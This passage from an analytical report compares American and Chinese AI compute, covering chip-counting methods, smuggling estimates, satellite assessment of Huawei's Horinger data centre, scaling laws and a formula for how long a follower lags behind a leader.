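Even if the inferences are right, they show only that China needed a good supercomputer, not the fastest one. CARDC's machine, unveiled in May 2016, was petascale (at least one petaflop/s), while Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place on the TOP500 a month later, ran at 93 petaflop/s. The United States held first place with Summit in 2018 and 2019, yet by April 2021 China had a hypersonic glide missile in service and the United States did not. Mark Lewis, a former Pentagon research director, blamed the American lag on a lack of urgency. He said that after the US Air Force published an unclassified report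 covering hypersonics in 2014, "we basically took our foot off the gas".

Software may have been scarcer than processors in China. A 2022 Washington Post investigation found more than 300 sales since 2019 of American technology, much of it engineering software, to Chinese groups working on hypersonics or missiles, often through private resellers. A Chinese scientist who worked in a laboratory that tests hypersonic vehicles told the newspaper that some things were impossible without foreign technology.

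One buyer of aerodynamics software, the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, played a key role in the 2021 test, according to two Chinese military scientists. The newspaper couldn't establish whether the designers had used the American programs for that test. But the academy bought them through middlemen when Chinese supercomputers were plentiful, which suggests it thought its own programs were worse.

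### Military demand for AI chips

Most of these examples involve simulation. Military demand for AI computing is newer and harder to measure. As of December 2026, there is no reliable public count of the AI chips that the American or Chinese armed forces use.

The Pentagon's public AI contracts look small beside commercial spending. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. If spent entirely on hardware, the full $800 million would have bought about a ninth of xAI's Colossus supercomputer. Classified spending may be much larger. But an army that buys access to a commercial model doesn't need its own training cluster, so its AI could depend more on its country's companies than on its own computers.

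Inside weapons, AI often has to run on very little hardware. Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance* reports on Chinese research from 2024 that used one Nvidia Jetson TX2i, a computer about the size of a credit card, to improve a scramjet, an engine used in some hypersonic missiles. The 1995 study includes a similar case, in which engineers developed a submarine detector on a machine of roughly 2,000 to 4,600 Mtops but expected the finished equipment to need only about 500. A national total of AI chips would be almost useless for measuring this kind of use.

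The nuclear weapons laboratories had the largest concentrations of computing power on Earth until the hyperscalers overtook them, according to The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds*. In a 2023 report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, doubted whether new low-precision AI chips would suit nuclear weapons simulations, and expected AI to complement those simulations rather than replace them. A country could therefore buy many AI chips without doing much for its nuclear weapons programme.

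### When computing was the limit

American weapons scientists ran into a computing limit after 1992. They had the test data and the expertise, but no existing machine could run the simulations they wanted. A National Academies report says they still face a limit, because their largest calculations would take weeks or months even on an exascale machine. The same report says that attracting and keeping skilled staff is perhaps the laboratories' biggest challenge. Much of the direct expertise behind the old nuclear tests, which a new computer can't replace, has been lost as people retired.

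Among military uses of computing, weather forecasting has benefited most predictably from more speed. In 1995 a workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a global forecast with grid points 120 km apart, but a 45 km grid required more than 10,000 Mtops. Goodman and colleagues expected an upgrade to over 100,000 Mtops to allow routine ten-day forecasts on grids as fine as 5 km. Forecasters already had the physics and the observations, so a faster machine improved forecasts almost at once.

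In other cases software was the limit. The American military's communications network in the Gulf was inadequate in late 1990 but worked efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991. Goodman and colleagues report that the improvement came entirely from better software, with no hardware upgrades.

Manufacturing can hold a country back for much longer. Chinese supercomputers led the TOP500 from June 2013 to November 2017. Yet Curriden (2023), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, noted that Chinese shipyards were still fitting new destroyers with German-designed engines, built in China under licence, until at least 2020. Chinese alternatives seemed to exist, so Curriden suspected they were worse in some way.

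## How is a country's AI compute counted, and how far does the answer depend on the count?

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so every national share is an estimate. Most estimates give the United States about five to 14 times as much AI compute as China. The range is wide partly because analysts count different things: the chips inside a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. It is also hard to compare the computing power of Chinese and American chips.

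### From Nvidia's accounts to a country's share

Most counts start with sales. Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and it reports its revenue every quarter. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold, so a chip that costs $30,000 and brings in $30 billion has sold about a million units. Press reports and research firms supply the prices. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes how Epoch AI tracks shipments from the major chip designers.

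Working out who bought the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia discloses that the large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one spends. Epoch AI takes each company's share from outside analysts. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

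Epoch AI then checks these shares against the buyers' own accounts. Analysts attributed about 11 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and the final estimate depends on several such judgements.

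Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies' compute from Nvidia's revenue on the models it sold in China, such as the H20, and assigns all of Huawei's Ascend AI chips to Chinese customers. By this count, Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. This figure leaves out smuggled chips, which are presumably included under "other" owners because Nvidia sold them. Five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

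Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, since most frontier developers don't own the ones they train on, according to Epoch AI. The first Colossus cluster belongs to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. OpenAI mostly rents its chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates how many it uses from the power capacity the company has disclosed. It converts each year's added megawatts into chips, assuming that OpenAI rents roughly the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time.

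### Customs records

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so analysts can trace them from there. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips had gone since 2022, and added the chips that China makes itself. About 72 per cent of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share was still rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

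何 also reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. For both figures to be right, the average AI chip in China must be about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Ranking countries by number of chips would nearly double China's share.

Customs records show a shipment's value and broad product category, but not how fast the chips inside are. Two countries can also record the same trade very differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but different rules for goods in transit could explain some of it, so the $3 billion figure is better evidence that something is wrong than of how many chips got through.

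### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

After counting chips, analysts convert the count to a common unit. Epoch AI uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, but that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, therefore halves the figure to 1,979 trillion.

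Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 1,500 trillion, or 0.76 of an H100. A data centre with 105,000 of them has

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 79,800 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's newer B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so a data centre with about 80,000 H100-equivalents has about 32,000 B300-equivalents. Comparing an American total in H100-equivalents with a Chinese total in B300-equivalents therefore overstates the ratio of American to Chinese compute by a factor of about 2.5.

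Peak speed also doesn't count the time a chip spends waiting for data. In this unit, a B200 is about as fast as a B300 and more than three times as fast as a 910C. But it has only about twice the 910C's memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A 910C is therefore worth about half a B200, rather than less than a third, for jobs that depend mainly on reading memory, such as answering one user at a time.

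Besides bandwidth, rated speed leaves out factors such as the links between chips and the quality of the software, and correcting for these might not help China. Measured by rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in the past year as the largest source of AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that rated speed may not match real performance.

Epoch AI published an alternative in November 2026, an index of how well chips run finished models that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Much of that difference comes from the newest chips, most of which go to the United States. So peak speed probably overstates the strength of American hardware if only memory bandwidth is considered,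 but may understate its advantage in running agents.

### Horinger from above

The 105,000 chips in the example are a good estimate for a real site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI worked out the site's capacity, mainly from satellite pictures. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Epoch AI left out the North zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, and AI servers, which have more than ten times the industry's average power density, would overheat there. Four buildings in the other two zones have plenty of cooling.

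The estimate for those four takes five steps:

1. Identify the cooling units by type and size, and calculate how much heat they can remove. This implies up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. Multiply by the share of server racks in use, reportedly about 76 per cent in that area. This leaves about 216 megawatts.
3. Work out which buildings are running. Water vapour above a cooling tower is one sign. Another is coloured "ghosts" around a fan, which show that it was turning when the satellite passed over. Three buildings were running by August 2026, with about 170 megawatts between them.
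4. Assume that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. Convert to a common unit. The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7 per cent of that capacity, with an interval of about 3 to 12 per cent.

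A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the world record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents. China's Horinger site reached the same size two years later, but the record had doubled about every seven months in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 in early 2028, fewer than the first Colossus had in February 2025.

One site could be unrepresentative, so Epoch AI also searched for AI data centres across China's main hubs. Only two others, Huawei's at Wuhu and VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Even in a single building, all of these chips together would have had about three fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2.

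Satellite pictures can also be used to check American companies. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt. Cooling indicates how much computing a building could support, but not which chips are inside or how busy they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that nobody had publicly assessed the method's strengths and limits, although several groups were relying on it.

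Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. So a site with a million H100-equivalents may not be able to use them all for one model.

### Smuggled chips

An ownership count that leaves out smuggling could miss a third of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

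Epoch AI estimated how much AI compute has been smuggled into China by combining the results of two methods. One starts from chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and newspaper investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 such chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for most of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts haven't ruled on most of these allegations, and chips that left their intended buyer may not have reached China.

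The alleged total therefore has to be lowered for false or unfinished cases and then raised for undetected smuggling. Suppose 141,000 arrived, half of the alleged 282,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true figure is 564,000. It would be 176,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.4 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's more careful simulations give a similar answer, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which is unknown. Epoch AI's central guess of 25 per cent is based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

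The other estimate is based on sellers inside China, where selling restricted chips isn't illegal and sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips a year, the total would be 150,000 a year. Reported sales by individual sellers range from a few dozen chips a month to deals involving thousands, so the average could be several times higher or lower. This approach gives a median estimate of 700,000.

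The two medians are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are based partly on the same cases. Other researchers have published lower totals. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, and the think tank CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Both figures fall well inside Epoch AI's range, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

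*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) investigates the routes rather than estimating the total. It uses Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asian countries, and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion of chips. Work like this could eventually narrow the range of estimates, because each new case gives some indication of how much investigators had been missing.

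Smuggling makes a big difference to the ownership count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million. China's legally imported and home-made chips come to about 1.2 million. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share from just over 5 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. The five American hyperscalers then own about 8 times as much compute as China, rather than about 14 times. The figure is about 10 times with the lowest smuggling estimate and less than 6 times with the highest.

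### Whose chips are they?

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. US export rules generally allow this, subject to checks on who the companies are and what they do with the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that an American agency was mapping these rentals after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Rented chips are included in China's total only if compute is counted by user, and the difference could be large. Suppose the United States contains nine times as much compute as China, and Chinese companies rent an amount abroad equal to a third of the compute in China. If the American total stays the same, counting by user lowers the ratio from 9 to 6.75.

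*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile has nearly as much computing power as the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Counting Hong Kong as part of China would raise China's total by about a third, but a count by user would exclude these chips because they aren't running any models.

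Pilz and colleagues counted known clusters and found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in their 2025 dataset was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds. Even so, this count gives China a larger share than the other counts do, perhaps partly because the dataset misses even more of the American hyperscalers' capacity. The American share has also grown since the dataset was compiled.

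Counting what each country makes in a year gives a far more extreme result. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Annual production is a useful measure of how far China could get on its own, but a poor measure of the compute it has, because China also buys and smuggles Nvidia chips. The American figure counts chips designed by American companies, although most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

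| What is counted | United States | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed AI clusters, early 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | about 75% | about 15% | 5 |
| Chips by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |
| Chips owned, without smuggling (Epoch AI) | 71% (five hyperscalers) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Chips owned, with the median smuggling estimate | 71% (five hyperscalers) | about 8.5% | about 8 |
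| Chips produced in 2026 (Institute for Progress) | 6.89 million B300-equivalents | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei only) | 43 to 111 |

The United States leads China in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the count. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of 9 to 1, while Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency) gives roughly 7 to 1. Both figures are defensible. A forecaster estimating how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run should probably count compute by user. To estimate what China could still run if the world cut it off, a forecaster should count by location, or by production if the cut-off is likely to last.

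### China's official totals and the idea of hidden capacity

China's government publishes its own totals. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on the blog of the data-centre company Introl, reports that China had 246 exaflop/s of computing capacity in June 2024 and was aiming for 300 in 2025. The post doesn't give the numerical precision of either figure. The 246 exaflop/s equal about 124,000 H100s if they are 8-bit operations, about 250,000 if they are 16-bit, and about 3.7 million if they are 64-bit.

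If China's official total for mid-2024 was measured at 16 bits, xAI's first Colossus cluster alone had more than four fifths as much by March 2025, at 200 exaflop/s. If it was measured at 64 bits, China would have had twice as much AI compute in mid-2024 as outside analysts think it had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Neither reading is very believable as a count of AI chips. Most likely, the total also includes ordinary servers and supercomputers, since Chinese officials use "computing power" for those as well.

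The growth target fits this explanation. Going from 246 to 300 exaflop/s is a 22 per cent increase in up to 18 months, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Officials may have set a target they expected to beat, but a total made up mostly of AI chips should have been growing much faster.

China certainly has some AI compute that nobody has noticed, but it is unclear whether the amount is large. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, which American rules bar from sale to China, on systems linked to the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. The chips prove that the rules can be evaded, but they are equivalent to only about 80 H100s.

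China would need about 14.6 million H100-equivalents in hidden chips to match the United States. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's frontier AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 16.5 million H100-equivalents if the world stock was 22 million. China had about 1.9 million, including the median estimate for smuggling. That many hidden chips would equal the capacity of about 180 sites like Horinger and, if they were Huawei's, would need around 30 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI searched for such sites, whose cooling equipment is visible from space, and found two of Horinger's size or slightly larger.

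Hidden capacity on a smaller scale is much more plausible and would still matter. If China secretly had twice as much compute as analysts think, the ratio would fall from about 9 to a little over 4. Smaller data centres are harder to spot than Horinger, and Nvidia chips need less power and cooling for the same speed. But the chips still have to be made somewhere, and Huawei's sales, Nvidia's sales and the smuggling estimates cover the main sources. These supply figures are better evidence against a huge secret stockpile than the satellite pictures are.

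### Projects that exist on paper

The Gulf states present the opposite problem, because their planned data centres are easier to find than their existing ones. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would support about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, and more with newer chips.

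A league table that counted the whole planned campus would put the Emirates well ahead of China, which had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The developers planned only 200 megawatts for the first phase, due in 2026, which would support about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7 per cent of China's stock. The Emirates could therefore rank second or far down the list, depending on whether the table counts planned capacity.

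Counting plans is also unfair to countries that don't announce them. The Federal Reserve charted planned AI clusters to 2030 but left out China because it had too little information. It also included some clusters with no completion date in the 2030 total. Both choices are sensible in a chart of announcements, but anyone who read it as a forecast would be comparing countries that publicise their plans with China, which mostly doesn't.

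Planned data centres may also never be built. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, brought on by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centres worldwide but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A gigawatt announced in Abu Dhabi should therefore probably count for less than one announced in Memphis, which isn't exposed to this risk in the same way.

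Even when the buildings are finished, it won't be obvious which country's compute they contain. OpenAI is one of the American companies behind the Abu Dhabi campus. If it uses most of the chips, a count by location would assign that compute to the Emirates, and a count by user would assign it to the United States.

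## How would more compute turn into better AI models?

Most of a country's AI chips never help to build its best model. Some run the systems that pick videos for Instagram users, some run chatbots, and many run experiments that produce nothing useful. The final training runs behind OpenAI's released models probably use about half a per cent of the world's AI compute. A country with far fewer chips than the United States can therefore do such a run, but usually later, and a rough formula can estimate the delay.

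### From the national stock to one training run

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, slightly below the 22 million implied by its smuggling estimate. Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

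The companies that build frontier models use only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's 0.62 million. Together they used 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million worldwide. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share would have been 51 per cent if only 12 million were running. Google and Meta together own about a third of all AI compute, but Google gives about half of its share to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

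OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 11 per cent of the working total. It split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and answering users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that 9.6 per cent of this went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went into experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

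| Stage | Share kept | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | | 20 million |
| Installed and running | 80% | 16 million |
| Used by OpenAI | 11% | 1.74 million |
| Used for R&D | about half | 870,000 |
| Used for final training runs | about 10% | 84,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it applies a 2024 share to a 2025 stock. That share also measures spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably get more than a tenth of the FLOP performed.

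The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An H100 working at a quarter of its 16-bit peak for 90 days does about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of that size needs about 52,000 H100s. China could do this with less than 3 per cent of its 1.9 million. Its national total limits any single run much less than it limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run beforehand and how many users they can serve afterwards.

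China also loses more at each stage. Epoch AI wrote in July 2025 that dozens of developers shared the country's chips, and that Huawei's software was prone to bugs and crashes. Some Chinese companies therefore planned to save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's chips to answer users. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60 per cent of the performance of an Nvidia H100, less than its rated speed would suggest.

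Spreading chips among companies makes the gap between individual developers wider than the gap between countries. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D compute in a year. OpenAI's $5 billion is 35 times MiniMax's spending and 23 times Z.ai's, while the national ratio is closer to 9. Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips than these two start-ups, so the comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of China's best-equipped companies.

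### What extra training compute buys

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves when its developer adds compute. The best-known ones describe pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection. The model's prediction error, called the loss, falls roughly as

loss = floor + a / C^b

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers measure. The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Since b is small, each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last.

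The most influential early rule for using more compute, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, favoured making models much larger while adding data more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so with 100 times the compute, a developer should build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), later researchers traced the disagreement partly to the small models in the 2020 experiments.

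A lower loss is useful only if it makes a model more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. By the paper's figures, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units to a model built by the same method, while the best models gained about 0.55 units a year from all causes. Ten times the compute therefore added about as much capability as the best models gained in eight months. The estimate depends on three generations of Meta's Llama models, which separately give between six and ten months.

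### Trial and error, and thinking time

Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from compute used after pre-training. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

Developers teach models to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the results depend on compute. They fitted the share of problems solved, P, with an S-shaped curve:

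P(C) = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

P₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

The ceiling depends on the method. For example, doing the last step of the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Once a model is near its ceiling, adding compute cannot make up for a worse method. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in small experiments fall behind in large ones, which puts developers who can only run small experiments at a disadvantage.

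Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning is this predictable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to twice the tested compute, but that results in coding and planning varied more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for all tasks. A country that doubles its compute can therefore be less sure of the gains from reinforcement learning than of those from pre-training.

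Compute also matters after training, because a model tends to give better answers when it runs longer on each question. A company short of chips may have to limit that time, so its customers could get worse results than the model can produce.

The size of the final training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability and to its developer's spending on R&D compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet scored 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

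### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, 50,000 chips can do the training that took 100,000 with the old method.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the saving grows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, after separating the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling price of using AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed level of compute, then worked out how much extra compute would have given the same gain. Their central estimate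 is sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes the stages after pre-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The highest of the main estimates differs slightly from the others because it measures the compute a follower needs to match what another developer has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, tracks the least compute used to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index over time. By its estimate, the compute needed to match a score halves about every two months. That may be faster than the fall in compute needed to advance the frontier.

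Gundlach and colleagues question whether a single yearly rate makes sense. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023, they attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and the 2022 change in scaling, both of which save more compute at larger scale. The extrapolation is very uncertain because their experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute they extrapolated to. If it's right, the developers with the most compute have gained most from better algorithms.

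Better data may also explain much of the progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and pay for carefully made examples, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Private datasets are harder for rivals to copy than algorithms published in papers.

### A rough estimate of the lag

Suppose a leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and a follower always has 1/R as much. After L years, the follower has g^L / R times what the leader has today. It reaches the leader's present level when g^L = R, so

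L = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 10 and g = 10, the follower is 12 months behind. With g = 15, it is about ten months behind.

The growth rate g is the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year. Physical compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year measured by new AI chips, as in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and about fivefold measured by the largest training runs. The table shows the lag in months for four combinations.

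| Compute ratio R | g = 10 (2.5 × 4) | g = 15 (5 × 3) | g = 30 (5 × 6) | g = 150 (2.5 × 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 (a Chinese start-up against OpenAI) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Most of these figures fall within the four to 14 months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. The predicted lag isn't very sensitive to the compute ratio. At g = 10, it rises only from eight months to 14 as the ratio goes from five to 14, the full range of published estimates. Doubling the ratio adds less than four months. Uncertainty about algorithms matters about as much but gets less attention in arguments about chip counts.

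The formula rests on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- Both sides grow at the same rate. The time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level depends on the follower's own growth, so if export controls cut that from tenfold to fivefold a year, the lag at R = 10 rises from 12 months to 17.
- Both sides learn new methods at the same time. If methods improve fourfold a year and the follower gets them six months late, a tenfold disadvantage becomes twentyfold, and the lag at g = 10 rises to about 16 months.
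- A method saves the same proportion at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it often saves more for the larger developer.
- Each side puts the same share of its chips into its best model. The share depends on how many companies divide the chips and how many users they serve.
- Only effective compute matters, and progress is smooth. Reasoning models broke the earlier trend, and a developer that missed such a change would fall behind faster than its chip count implied.

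### How a follower can catch up

Copying an AI advance takes fewer resources than discovering it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10^25.

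But copying takes time. A company that understood a rival's new method the day it was released might still need three months for a training run. Leaders also copy followers, which is especially easy when the followers publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Open-weight models let a follower skip much of the work. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, which was 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. A company that downloaded the pre-trained model could in principle repeat the reinforcement learning with less than a twenty-fifth of the total compute. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, this helps American, European and Gulf developers more than it helps the leading Chinese ones.

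A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks those exchanges might contain 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models. Larger distilled models retain more of the original's ability. On a hard school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

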